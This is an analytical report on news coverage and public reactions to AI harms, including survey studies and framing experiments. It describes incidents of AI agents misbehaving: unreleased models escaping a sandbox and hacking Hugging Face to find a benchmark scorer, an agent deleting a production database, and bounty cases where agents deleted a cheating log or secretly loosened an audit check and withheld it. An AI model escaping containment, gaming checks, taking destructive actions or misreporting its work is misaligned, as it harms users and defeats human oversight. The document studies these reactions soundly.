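*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* is the most detailed comparison between countries. The researchers began with about 921,000 links to English-language articles published between January 2022 and October 2024 in the United States, the United Kingdom, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. They kept the 178,172 links that led to recognised news sites and were able to download 31,252 of those articles. The rest had disappeared or required a subscription or sign-up.

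OpenAI's GPT-4o then picked out articles that described an effect of AI and summarised the negative effects, finding 36,793 harms in 12,385 articles. The model assigned each harm to one of seven categories from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue that merges 56 earlier lists of AI risks. The researchers checked its choices against 300 harms they had sorted by hand. It scored 0.90 out of 1 on F1, which combines the share of a category's cases that the model found with the share of its choices that were right.

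The 40% figure comes from those 12,385 articles. It is much higher than the OECD's because an article about a new hiring tool counts here even if it mentions possible bias only in the tenth paragraph, while the OECD's monitor includes only events that caused harm or plausibly could have.

The table gives the share of each country's articles that covered four of the seven categories. An article could cover more than one.

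| | Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Malicious use | Discrimination and toxic content | Misinformation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | 44.6% | 32.5% | 24.2% | 18.9% |
| United States | 37.3% | 31.1% | 20.2% | 19.5% |
| United Kingdom | 36.8% | 38.0% | 21.2% | 18.4% |
| Australia | 34.5% | 38.6% | 20.5% | 21.9% |
| India | 28.9% | 34.5% | 15.5% | 16.4% |
| Israel | 25.1% | 34.9% | 25.9% | 15.4% |

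News coverage in South Africa and the United States focused most on harms such as inequality and environmental damage, while coverage in the other four countries focused most on malicious use. Failures and limitations of AI systems, the category closest to the incidents of 2026, accounted for 21.4% of articles in Israel, 20.0% in the United States, and less elsewhere. Overreliance on AI and loss of human control over decisions got the least attention, at 9.3% of all articles.

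The evidence for national differences is stronger in some categories than in others. The researchers tested each category separately and counted a difference as significant if chance alone would produce one that large less than 5% of the time. The differences for socioeconomic harm, malicious use, discrimination and system failures were well below that threshold. Those for misinformation (2.6%) and overreliance (4%) were only just below it, and neither would remain significant after a standard correction for running seven tests. The difference for privacy was not significant.

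The reasons for the differences are mostly guesswork. The researchers suggest that the legacy of apartheid may explain why South African outlets write more about discrimination, but they say they are not experts on the countries of the Global South. Their sample also included only free, English-language news. Many people in Israel, India and South Africa follow the news in other languages, so the table may not reflect what they read.

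### The same category with opposite meanings

The researchers also compared US outlets by political leaning, using ratings from the website Media Bias Fact Check. Outlets rated "right" wrote about discrimination and toxic content in 36.1% of their articles, compared with 24.9% for those rated "left". The two groups covered different kinds of cases. Right-leaning outlets complained that Google's Gemini had depicted America's founding fathers as people of colour and that ChatGPT was biased against conservatives. Left-leaning outlets wrote about mortgage software that discriminated against applicants of colour and about a pregnant woman whom police arrested after a false facial-recognition match.

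Malicious use followed the same pattern, with 43.1% on the right and 36.2% on the left. Right-leaning outlets often feared a government making AI "woke", while left-leaning outlets often feared someone spreading far-right conspiracy theories. The two sides were almost level on misinformation. On AI system failures, left-leaning outlets tended to describe chatbots whose safeguards users could easily break, while right-leaning ones concentrated on AI that might escape control or wipe out humanity. These differences in framing come from examples the researchers selected, so there is no count of how typical they are.

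Outlets rated "right-center" covered socioeconomic and environmental harm more than any other group (40.2%), and those rated "right" covered it least (25.7%), so coverage did not change steadily from left to right. The "right" group supplied only 5.8% of the 7,893 American articles, or roughly 460, so a few websites that publish heavily could account for much of its profile.

The study also cites 2018 research on Britain, which found that right-leaning outlets stressed economics and national security while left-leaning ones stressed bias and privacy. A later study of British headlines found no strong polarisation.

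### From business news to mixed feelings

Older research found that news coverage of AI was fairly favourable. Nielsen summarised this research in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, written for the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford. In the 2018 British study, J. Scott Brennen and colleagues tied nearly 60% of AI articles to industry products, initiatives or announcements. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. Canadian researchers found that reporters treated AI more as business than as science and quoted very few critics. Saba Rebecca Brause and coauthors reviewed 30 published studies and concluded that most had found "largely positive evaluations and economic framing". In Entman's terms, the typical story defined AI as a commercial opportunity, which left little need to identify a cause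 of harm or a remedy.

Most of this work predates the boom in coverage that followed ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Nguyen and Hekman (2022), in *The news framing of artificial intelligence*, analysed 3,098 articles from the New York Times, the Guardian, Wired and Gizmodo and found that coverage had already grown more critical over the previous decade. This is compatible with Brause's result, since coverage can be positive on average while becoming less so. Those four outlets also follow technology more closely than a typical local paper does.

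The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes a study of AI coverage before and after the arrival of ChatGPT. João Magalhães and Rik Smit examined the New York Times, the Dutch De Volkskrant and Brazil's Folha de S.Paulo from June 2020 to September 2023. They found fascination with the new systems but also much tension and doubt, and all three newspapers compared AI to nuclear weapons or climate change. The newspapers also assumed that AI would transform society whatever anyone did, even if nobody knew how.

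Magalhães argues that this assumption served the interests of big technology companies and that journalists should have given more space to people who want to resist the technology. That is a judgement about what newspapers should do, and an editor could reply that AI really was spreading fast. But Magalhães does identify something that a count of positive and negative stories would miss, which is that even a worried article can leave readers thinking their only choice is to adapt.

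So the cheerful tone that older studies found no longer describes leading newspapers well. It is less certain whether that tone has faded elsewhere, and the six-country study can't show this because it analysed only the harms in each article. Economic framing may have persisted but become more negative, since socioeconomic and environmental harm was the most common category of risk in the American sample.

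### What nobody reports, nobody counts

Judging whether the press covers AI's harms in proportion requires a count of those harms that doesn't come from the press. The main databases can't provide one. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) combines three of them, with 7,027 entries from the OECD's monitor, 1,478 from a repository called AIAAIC and 1,200 from the AI Incident Database. All 9,705 entries come from news reports, so using them to check press coverage is close to circular. Even the six-country study is slightly circular, because the researchers took nine of their 40 search terms from articles in the AI Incident Database.

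*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) lists three things that a raw count mixes together: how much people use AI, how often each use causes harm, and how likely anyone is to notice and report the harm. In simplified form,

entries = uses × harms per use × share of harms reported.

Suppose that in one year people have 2 million conversations with a chatbot, one in 10,000 causes harm, and 5% of those harms reach an incident database, giving it 10 entries. If the next year there are twice as many conversations and reporters pick up twice the share of harms, the database gains 40 entries. A newspaper could truthfully report that incidents had quadrupled, even though actual harm had only doubled and the risk per conversation had not changed.

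Counts of AI incidents can change because of how cases are reported and collected, not only because of how many occur. The AI Incident Database recorded more cases in the first ten months of 2025 than in all of 2024, but its editor, Daniel Atherton, told Booth that part of the rise reflects closer media scrutiny. Chen, Shen and Sivasubramanian (2024), in *Cluster Analysis of AI Incident Journalism*, attribute a dip in reports in 2022 to gaps in data collection. In early 2026 Atherton searched news outlets and fact-checking sites in the Balkans and found cases that the database had missed. One was a 2023 scam video using the likeness of the Croatian footballer Luka Modrić, which was missed because nobody had looked for such scams in Croatian.

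Some harms are unlikely to become news. Someone wrongly denied a loan by an algorithm may never learn that AI was involved. Simon Mylius, a researcher affiliated with MIT, told Booth that losses of privacy and the erosion of rights are hard to see in any single incident, even though they add up. European and Californian laws now require developers to report incidents to the authorities, but only the most serious ones. The OECD plans to add court rulings, regulators' decisions and direct submissions to its monitor, which would make it less dependent on what editors choose to cover.

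Researchers are also trying to correct the existing incident counts. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) borrows methods from disease surveillance. For self-driving cars, it divides the number of incidents by the miles the cars have driven in California. For deepfakes, where no such record exists, it estimates use from the popularity of the software on the code-sharing site GitHub, a much rougher measure. It also uses Google search data to separate surges of attention from changes in risk. But people also search more when a danger is growing, so the correction could remove part of a real increase in risk.

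### Blaming AI for the November 2026 outages

Reporters can also link AI to harm it may not have caused. On 11 November 2026, Microsoft's email and office services failed around the world. Two days later the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded flights across the United States for more than four hours, and the following Monday customers of several large banks reported outages.

The first explanations had little to do with AI. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026), an AP story, reported that Microsoft partly blamed a failure during a server upgrade. The FAA's trouble began with unstable old equipment. But AI was already in the headlines. *Could everything be broken?* (ABC News, 2026), a wire story of 15 November, listed "AI chaos" beside the grounded jets and the Microsoft outage. The chaos seems to have been a scandal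 over an AI billionaire's alleged affair. A reader who saw only the headline could easily have taken it for a third technical breakdown.

Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin then told Fox News that a technology expert had suggested "super intelligence" might be responsible for the outages, and added, "I believe that it's the SI." His theory was that AI rewrites code too quickly for older systems to cope. Newsweek's headline, *DHS Says AI Could Be Responsible For Outages* (Edwards), presented Mullin's remark as the department's position. Fortune gave its article (Lichtenberg, 2026) two titles. *Homeland Security chief floats AI as the cause of outages* describes the remark fairly, but "The Trump White House is starting to admit AI is breaking the internet" treats an official's guess as an established fact, because "admit" implies that the claim is true.

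The press had reason to report the theory that AI caused the outages, because it came from a cabinet secretary. But the administration said there was "zero" indication that the outages were linked or that criminals had caused them, and Microsoft said its own outage did not stem from AI. ABC News' *What to know about recent tech outages spurring cyberattack fears* (2026) covered the rival suspicion that hackers were to blame, which officials also rejected.

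AI was indirectly connected to the outages. AI tools have been finding security flaws faster than before, companies and agencies are rushing to patch them, and hurried patches can break things. In their later version of the AP story, Grantham-Philips and colleagues reported that the director of national intelligence blamed this kind of patching for an outage at the National Security Agency. Kitson's (2026) headline, *Old infrastructure, AI-driven fixes behind wave of US outages*, named both causes and gave readers a better idea of what had happened than "AI is breaking the internet" did. These headlines are too few to establish how common the error was, but they show how a guess became more certain as it passed from an expert to a minister to a headline, much as Kasperson and colleagues' account of signal stations would predict.

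### Alarmism and the company line

Critics accuse the press of two nearly opposite faults. Many people in the technology industry complain that coverage is relentlessly negative and dwells on "killer robots". Nirit Weiss-Blatt, an independent researcher, calls the problem "AI panic" and argues that stories about human extinction draw attention away from discrimination, inequality and environmental damage. Other critics say reporters follow the industry's lead and repeat its claims about what AI can do. Nielsen thinks the research largely supports this second criticism.

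"Panic" is a poor description of AI news in general. Incidents and hazards make up a few per cent of the events in the OECD's count, and their share is flat or falling. In the six-country study, the most common risks were malicious use and socioeconomic and environmental harm, including the kinds of present-day problems that Weiss-Blatt says get crowded out. Weiss-Blatt could still be right about prominence, because these studies give every item equal weight, a weakness Entman pointed out.

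The evidence for the second charge, that companies set the agenda, is more direct because Brennen's team counted who was quoted and what prompted each story. But that evidence is old, and the six-country study did not record journalists' sources, so it can't show whether companies still do so to the same extent.

The same article can be both alarmist about an AI system and too trusting of the company that built it. When newsrooms reported OpenAI's July statement, many took the company's account of events on trust and added the word "rogue" themselves. Repeating the 2018 source count on 2026 coverage would do more to settle the argument than another tally of positive and negative headlines.

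## How online communities react to reports of AI misbehaviour

After OpenAI announced on 21 July 2026 that its models had broken into Hugging Face, software developers discussing the incident online mostly asked how the models had got out. AI safety researchers asked what the models had been trying to achieve, and many general users asked whether the story was marketing. OpenAI's short statement left enough unexplained for people to keep arguing about all three questions.

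### Developers and security professionals on the failed containment

The user mfiguiere (2026) started the main thread on the announcement on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. An early comment set out the attack in four technical steps. Another user was shocked that OpenAI had let "their testing run wild". ibejoeb objected that the company had taken precautions, and wanted to discuss "how the containment failed and how to mitigate it". ameliaquining replied that OpenAI's newest model was better at attacking systems than its staff and older models were at defending them, which would mean that a better sandbox would help only until the next model arrived.

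Commenters also looked for inconsistencies in the story. One, who thought OpenAI's staff might be "exaggerating a bit", asked why the models would attack Hugging Face when anyone could download the ExploitGym tasks from GitHub. The question went unanswered until August, when the outside investigators reported that the agents had mainly been trying to find out how the scorer worked.

Several security professionals cared more about who was responsible for the mechanism than about the mechanism itself. Marcus Hutchins joked in a LinkedIn post that lawyers would have written his press release. The National (2026) also quoted a less well-known part of the post, in which Hutchins described a "similar experience" when his side warned OpenAI that North Korean hackers were abusing ChatGPT. His low opinion of the statement may therefore have come partly from earlier dealings with the company, which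 people who saw only the joke couldn't have known about.

In Entman's terms, these readers mostly saw OpenAI's decisions as the cause, and tighter isolation and closer monitoring as the remedy. OpenAI's August report, in which the company admitted that its usual monitors had not been running, largely supports this view. But the view does little to explain the behaviour of the agents that wrote that the attack was probably unauthorised and carried on anyway.

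### Safety researchers on the models' goals

Discussion on LessWrong and the EA Forum, where many people who worry about AI risk write, focused mainly on that behaviour. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*, from a blog with many of the same readers, called the attack a "textbook-perfect example" of an AI pursuing success at its task in unintended ways. It argues that after companies train a model to predict text, they reward it for succeeding at tasks such as coding and hacking, which teaches it to succeed by whatever means happened to work in training.

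Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* collected reactions from X, forums and researchers. One contributor, David Spies, had studied ExploitGym, a test that gives a model a known software flaw and checks whether the model can use that particular flaw to break in. Spies argued that an agent that saw two ways in could not be sure which would count, so it had a reason to look for the answer key. The investigators later reported a similar motive.

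Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, warned his own side against overclaiming. Many people he knew were saying the attack proved that current alignment techniques (methods for making models behave as their developers intend) don't work. He called this argument invalid because he suspected OpenAI had not applied any alignment training to some of the models. He feared that people making the argument would "look foolish when more evidence comes out". Astral Codex Ten called this a useful reminder but pointed out that Shlegeris was guessing too.

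At least one poster did back down. In the LessWrong post *OpenAI's myopia just keeps causing alignment problems*, Fiora Starlight blamed OpenAI's "sheer lack of respect for the minds that they're training" and thought Anthropic did better. In an edit to the post, Starlight writes of having "lost bayes points", a forum joke about credit for accurate predictions, and describes the belief that Claude was better as a failed prediction. The reason may be that Anthropic had disclosed three intrusions by its own models in July.

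Some safety researchers favoured a less alarming interpretation. AI risk researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh told Fortune (2026) that the attack was reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend. He saw no sign of a model pretending to pursue one goal while secretly pursuing another, which would have worried him more. Beth Barnes of METR gave OpenAI credit for testing models with reduced refusals, since a company could avoid trouble by not running such tests.

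### General users on whether it was marketing

On Tildes, a small general discussion site, the top comment on *Unreleased OpenAI model escapes containment and hacks into Hugging Face* joked that OpenAI had adopted "Anthropic's fearmongering marketing tactics". The comment had 51 votes, five more than the story itself. In *The first known runaway AI agent*, the developer Alderson had the impression, not based on a count, that most commenters thought the incident was a stunt. Alderson disagreed with them.

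Casey Newton of Platformer encountered the same theory on Bluesky, along with two other reasons not to worry. A user called Archer argued that software has no intentions and that "the only intent comes from the prompt that starts the action". Another, Geoff, wrote that the model had merely learned from "Reddit hacker stories and sci-fi". In response to Archer, Newton argued that a company can be responsible for its models without fully controlling them. He also argued that people should worry more if science fiction about dangerous AI helps to produce dangerous AI.

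Archer was right that human-sounding verbs can mislead, but the prompt can't be the whole explanation. Astral Codex Ten notes that ExploitGym tells models to use the intended method, which did not include breaking into another company. Geoff's theory about where the behaviour came from might well be true, but it doesn't address how dangerous the behaviour is.

Others lost patience with the sceptics. *Natürlich war es kein PR-Stunt* ("Of course it wasn't a PR stunt"; Weiß, 2026) quoted an X post by Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. Miles wrote that some people become "staggeringly credulous as long as the story sounds cynical". Astral Codex Ten added that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said the company paused training after the incident, which would be an expensive way to get publicity. The blog promised to "eat crow" if the pause turned out to have another cause.

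The sceptics' question was still worth asking, because both companies had a story to promote. The Chinese open model had only analysed the logs after the attack and had not identified the culprit, but Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, reposted commentary saying it had made a "heroic stand" against the attacker. Some Hacker News users had also enjoyed the model's involvement, and one called it the "cherry on top".

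Not all users had fixed views. On the Privacy Guides forum, a user who shared OpenAI's statement on the first evening admitted underestimating how much damage a misaligned model could do.

### The PocketOS confession

In late April 2026, an AI agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. The agent's apology became better known than the damage. PocketOS was using Cursor, a coding tool, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. According to Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, the agent was doing a routine job in a test copy of the company's system when its login details failed to match. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud host, which held the live database and the backups stored with it. The deletion took about nine seconds, and the disruption lasted 30 hours.

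The founder, Jer Crane, asked the agent to explain its actions and published its answer on X under the title *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The post had more than 6.8 million views within four days. The agent's reply began by quoting a rule, apparently one of Crane's own, that it must never guess, then continued "that's exactly what I did" and added "I didn't understand what I was doing before doing it." IBTimes UK's *Startup Says AI Agent Went Rogue, Deleted Database, and Broke Live Systems* highlighted its statement that it had violated "every principle" it was given.

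Crane complained mainly about "systemic failures" at two technology suppliers, but many people remembered the agent's confession instead. Gizmodo's headline described the agent as debasing itself. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, told Leib that a "rogue customer AI" was involved, then described two ordinary faults: the agent had an access key with full permissions, and it had used an old deletion route that lacked Railway's usual delay. Railway recovered the data that Sunday, within 30 minutes of reaching Crane. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry dated the next day, still listed "significant data loss" and attributed the harm to the agent's "autonomous decision".

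*An AI agent deleted our production database. The agent's confession is below*, a Hacker News thread posted under the name jeremyccrane, drew 407 comments in six hours. Commenters harshly criticised the poster. One suggested a better title, "I deleted our production database using AI". Others asked why the company had kept no backups with a second provider, and one said they would "never, ever" trust the company with data after a post that blamed everybody else.

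The confession persuaded people because it was specific, written in the first person and consistent with what had happened. People also tend to believe statements that make the speaker look bad, because a person who confesses usually faces consequences. That reasoning doesn't apply to a model, which faces none.

An agent's confession that it deleted something is weak evidence of why it did so. When a user asks an agent to explain itself, the model generates new text from the record of the session, which includes its instructions, the commands it ran and the user's angry question. One Hacker News commenter described this as "looking at the log and telling you a story". Another model or a person could have written much the same confession from the same log without having deleted anything.

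Some rough numbers show how little such a confession should change a reader's mind. Suppose a reader thinks it 50% likely that the agent really acted on an unchecked guess. Suppose also that the model would write "I guessed" in 90% of cases where this was true and in 80% of cases where something else had gone wrong, since the rule against guessing was there in the session for it to repeat. The confession should then raise the reader's estimate only to

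(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8) ≈ 0.53, or 53%.

The percentages are invented, and only the gap between 90% and 80% matters. If a model would apologise in nearly the same words whatever the cause, readers can learn almost nothing about the cause from its apology.

Commenters disagreed about whether models have any insight into themselves. One pointed out that people also make up reasons for what they do, citing experiments on patients whose brain hemispheres had been surgically separated. Another cited Anthropic's research on introspection as proof that models can sometimes report their internal states. A third replied by quoting the same research's finding that they fail most of the time. One user concluded that models have "limited and unreliable access" to their internal states, which seems about right.

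In July 2025, an agent from the coding company Replit deleted a live database during a freeze on changes, then accurately admitted that it had acted without permission (Fortune, 2025). But it also told the user, Jason Lemkin, that he could not restore the data. According to the software writer Jack Vanlightly, Lemkin tried anyway and recovered it.

The chain of thought that OpenAI published in August is better evidence than a confession of this kind. The agents generated it while they worked, before anyone had accused them, and it influenced what they did next. It can still mislead readers about how a model reached its decision.

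### What people are disagreeing about

Many of these quarrels fit a pattern that Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) found in earlier debates about AI. For *Method, Mind, and Morality*, they used software to sort millions of newspaper articles and Twitter posts from 2018 to 2024 into topics, then discussed the topics with AI professionals in 57 interviews, 30 in 2021 and 27 in 2023. The interviewees struggled to keep up with new information, talk about AI with people outside their field, decide who was responsible for AI's effects and weigh competing goals. Anthis and colleagues argue that people use frames to cope with these difficulties.

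They identify three main debates, which concern method, mind and morality. The first is about whether developers design an AI's abilities or the abilities emerge from large-scale training. The second is about whether an AI is a tool or something more like a person, and the third is especially about whether to speed up or slow down AI development. The debate about mind appeared in the PocketOS thread, where one user compared the model to a machine that will chop off any hand put inside it. Another recommended thinking of it as an eager intern or a disgruntled employee, because that would remind people to put safeguards in place. Despite their opposite views of the model, both users were telling people to be careful about what it could access.

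The study was designed to build a theory, so it can't show how common each frame is. Its interviewees all worked in AI, and its data end before the incidents of 2026.

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, analysed arguments in more detail. They used a group of language models to extract 1,943 conclusions about AI, and the premises behind each one, from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast, an American show with many technology guests. Two people checked the results for 30 speakers. Each premise was a current fact, a forecast, a causal claim, a definition or a value judgement. In 76% of cases, the speaker left at least one premise unstated.

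The researchers then paired every optimistic conclusion on a topic with every pessimistic one. For existential risk, meaning human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects, this gave 87 × 106 = 9,222 pairs. They removed 40 in which both conclusions came from the same person. The last column shows how many of the remaining pairs contradicted each other, meaning that nobody could consistently hold both views.

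| Topic | Optimistic conclusions | Pessimistic conclusions | Pairs compared | Contradictory pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risk | 87 | 106 | 9,182 | 82.0% |
| Jobs | 66 | 36 | 2,358 | 36.9% |
| Human relationships | 36 | 29 | 1,030 | 25.7% |

On jobs and relationships, optimists and pessimists mostly made points that could both be true. On existential risk they disagreed. The AI scientist Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, for example, differed over how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from a failure. The two sides rarely disagreed about present facts or whether extinction would be bad. Values and definitions mattered more in the debate about AI companions. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman did not dispute figures showing that a companion app reduced loneliness, but he questioned whether comfort from an artificial partner was the right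 thing to measure.

Podcast guests have hours to explain themselves, while people in a comment thread usually don't. The language models also had to infer unspoken premises, and a guest who offered several conclusions appears in many pairs. Still, the distinction is useful for understanding the Hugging Face arguments. The investigation could count against the stunt theory because that was a claim about facts, but publishing more logs won't settle whether an agent has "intent", since that depends partly on how the word is defined.

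### Examples chosen to spread

Some safety researchers have looked for cases of misbehaviour that would hold a wide audience's attention. *Misalignment Bounty* (Turtayev, Fedorova and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition that Palisade Research, an AI safety group, ran from 5 August to 9 September 2025. Palisade asked the public for examples of AI agents pursuing unintended or unsafe goals. The first of its eight criteria was "viral potential", and another was that a few sentences should be enough to explain the case. Entries also had to be plausible, and the misbehaviour had to arise without contrived prompts.

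The organisers ran each entry with an agent based on OpenAI's o3 model. A language model screened the logs, people reviewed the examples, and nine of the 295 submissions won between $250 and $1,000. In the top entry, the agent had to solve an eight-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzle by hand, submitting at most 25 moves at a time. It wrote a program to generate all 255 moves and tried to submit them together. When the game flagged this as cheating, the agent tried to delete the file that recorded the violation.

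Another winner is relevant to the PocketOS confession. An agent auditing financial transactions had to flag more of them as suspicious to pass a check. It lowered the threshold for suspicion from 10,000 to 1,000 and changed the total in the report from 0 to 5. It also fixed a real bug. When asked afterwards what it had done, it said the task was complete, didn't mention the changed threshold and declined to describe its steps. Unlike Crane's agent, which accused itself of everything, this one admitted nothing, so an agent's tone is not a good guide to what it did.

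The organisers arguably selected these examples for effect. Contributors could keep revising a scenario until the agent misbehaved, and the judges then favoured the most shareable results. Turtayev and colleagues acknowledge that this is "distinct from finding unprompted misbehavior in the wild", and they did not test whether small changes to the prompts would remove the behaviour. In one winning entry, the prompt included a threat to punish the agent, and a scripted character urged it to help with an escape, details that a two-sentence summary could easily leave out.

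Nine of the 295 entries, or about 3%, won a prize, but like other staged tests, the competition can't show how often agents misbehave in ordinary use. To their credit, the organisers marked suggestive wording in red and published the submissions so that others could check them.

### Why threads look more heated than the public

Online reactions go through a similar but unplanned selection, because the people who comment are mostly those with something to say. Suppose 1,000 people read a story about a rogue agent: 900 are mildly concerned and close the page without commenting, 60 think it is a hoax and say so, and 40 are terrified and say so. Among the commenters, 60% would then call the story a hoax and 40% would be terrified, and the view held by 90% of readers would be missing.

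A few people can also write much of a thread. In the Hacker News discussion of the Hugging Face attack, one user posted at least six comments in under seven hours, four of them about protecting home computers from hostile AI. A tally of comments instead of people would count that one user's worry four times.

Ranking systems then determine which comments most people see. Hacker News and Tildes move popular comments up the page, which favours quick jokes over long corrections that few readers will finish. X's main feed favours posts that are likely to get responses, including angry ones. No study seems to have measured how much ranking changed the mix of reactions to the 2026 incidents. Newton's Bluesky replies and Astral Codex Ten's highlights are also selections made by writers with strong views.

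Even accurate counts can be hard to interpret. A view of Crane's post means only that it appeared on a screen; the viewer may not have agreed with it or become afraid. Crane told Leib that he was "still extremely bullish on AI" and would keep using it every day, although he no longer thought people fully understood the risks. A researcher who sorted his viral post by tone would probably have classified him as an opponent of AI.

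Jokes are even harder to interpret. On Hacker News, one user responded to the sandbox escape with "Good bot", and another replied that the good bot would eventually kill all humans because someone had asked it for world peace. Software that sorts comments by sentiment might classify the first as support for AI and the second as fear of extinction. The developer Simon Willison (2026) noted that Hugging Face joined in the joking in September. It added a message to its website's security file telling AI agents that they could find a hacking benchmark on GitHub, with "no need to hack us".

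## What experiments show about the effect of wording and messages

Survey experiments test how a text affects its readers by randomly giving respondents different texts and comparing their answers. Because only chance decides who reads what, a difference too large to be due to chance probably comes from the text. Counts of headlines and posts can't show this effect, because people who follow different news also differ in other ways.

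Few researchers have run experiments on how wording affects public opinion of AI. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes. Only 12.4%, or about 31, used survey experiments, and hardly any dealt with artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people at most mental work. Nobody seems to have randomly assigned people to read either a "rogue agent" version or a plainer version of the Hugging Face story. The evidence on such stories comes from experiments with related texts, some focus groups and one public lecture.

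### Articles that describe AI as thinking

Critics of phrases like "went rogue" assume that human-sounding language changes what readers believe about AI. Hou, Hao and colleagues tested this on 815 Americans between January and May 2026 (*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, 2026). They recruited people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and excluded anyone who had studied computer science or AI. Participants answered questions about AI before and after reading three articles totalling seven or eight pages.

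Four of the packets came from neutral explainers. Two covered large language models, the technology behind chatbots, and two covered recommendation systems, which choose what to show people on sites such as Netflix and Amazon. For each technology, the researchers edited the same articles into a human-like version and a plain version. The plain version replaced verbs that people associate with humans, and often described AI as a tool that somebody uses instead of as the one acting. In the human-like version, for example, language models "behave in ways" that established theories rule out, and nobody fully understands "how they think". In the plain version, they "exhibit patterns" that challenge those theories, and nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them".

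A fifth packet, which the researchers called "Doomsday", contained unedited extracts from three articles on the dangers of AI: an overview of catastrophic risks, a report on the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's warnings when he left Google, and Anthropic's account of staged tests in which models resorted to blackmail. The researchers included this packet, which only 97 people read, to check that a single reading session could change people's views at all.

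The 13 measures drawn from the questions covered who is to blame when AI causes harm, whether people might lose control of it, whether it will replace doctors, teachers and other experts, how much safety testing can achieve, and whether AI is good for society. Human-like wording had no clear effect on any of these measures.

Hou and colleagues judged this with Bayes factors. A factor of 5 in favour of "no effect" means the results would be five times as likely if the wording made no difference as if it made a difference of a plausible size. The researchers counted factors above 3 as moderate evidence and above 10 as strong. With both technologies combined, 12 of the 13 measures gave moderate evidence of no effect, with factors between 3.8 and 9.2. The other measure, on whether AI will teach children as well as human teachers do, was inconclusive.

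Readers of the packets with human-sounding language did not shift responsibility from the developer to the AI system any more than other readers did. This finding counts against the argument that such language helps companies avoid blame.

The Doomsday packet did change some views. The table shows how far each group's average answer moved on three five-point scales. Depending on the scale, a higher score means a better opinion of AI's effect on society, more faith in safety testing, or more worry about losing control.

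| Packet | AI's effect on society | Faith in safety testing | Worry about losing control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models, human-like | +0.13 | +0.18 | −0.29 |
| Language models, plain | +0.13 | +0.27 | −0.41 |
| Recommendation systems, human-like | +0.10 | +0.16 | −0.75 |
| Recommendation systems, plain | +0.05 | +0.13 | −0.69 |
| Doomsday | −0.40 | −0.32 | −0.14 |

Among readers of the doomsday text, opinion of AI's effect on society fell from 2.25 to 1.85 (Bayes factor about 147,000), and faith in safety testing fell from 2.17 to 1.85 (Bayes factor about 37). Their views on whether users or developers are to blame for harm, and their overall view of whether AI will replace human workers, hardly changed.

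The researchers asked different questions about losing control before and after the reading, so agreement in the last column would probably have dropped whatever people had read. Before reading, people judged statements such as that AI can influence opinions, which is easy to accept. Afterwards, one of the statements was that humans may no longer be able to turn advanced AI off. This probably explains why every group, even the Doomsday group, seems less worried after reading.

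Comparing the groups with each other avoids this problem. Worry fell least among Doomsday readers. Their drop was about 0.2 points smaller than that of readers of the language-model packets, and almost 0.6 points smaller than that of readers of the recommendation packets. Hou and colleagues compared the Doomsday group only with its own earlier answers, and called the result on control inconclusive. The packet may well have raised worry about control without their test detecting it, though 97 readers are too few for much confidence.

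The experiment's main weakness as evidence about incident coverage is that the edited articles were neutral explainers in which nothing went wrong. Phrases like "the model thinks" may affect readers of a story about a break-in even if they have no effect in a passage about arithmetic. The experiment is also better at ruling out large effects than small ones. When the researchers repeated the analysis assuming any effect would be half as big, the number of language-model measures giving moderate evidence of no effect fell from seven to two, out of 13.

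The groups were not perfectly matched. The researchers dropped people who failed a reading test, which removed 38 of the 200 who were given the plain language-model packet but only nine of the 200 who were given the human-like recommendation packet. Before reading anything, the two language-model groups also differed by 0.36 points in their opinion of AI's effect on society, nearly as much as opinion changed among people who read the Doomsday packet. Measuring how much each person changed, instead of comparing only the final answers, corrects for much of this problem.

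Explaining what AI is may do more than changing the verbs. The FrameWorks Institute's *Methods Supplement: Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes a pilot survey in which some Americans initially defined AI as a sentient, autonomous being. The two most effective definitions the institute tested made people more likely to understand that AI detects patterns in data, and less likely to focus on consciousness. But only 21% of participants said their understanding had changed. These definitions gave people new information, while Hou and colleagues deliberately kept the information the same.

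### Jobs and children ahead of extinction

People can accept that a danger is real without wanting to act on it. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) examined which messages about AI would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. The study surveyed 1,063 Americans from five online panels on 20 and 21 October 2025, with quotas and weights to match the population.

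Researchers tested 18 messages, three each on jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each respondent saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set. This method, called maximum difference scaling, prevents people from rating everything highly. A score of zero means people picked a message as most compelling about as often as least compelling.

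Messages about jobs scored highest and those about existential risk lowest. The three messages about children also did very well, and their scores were the most consistent. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did modestly, and people more often picked those about inequality and mental health as the least persuasive. One message, about a chatbot therapist that made its user doubt reality, lowered the mental health average, which was about zero without it.

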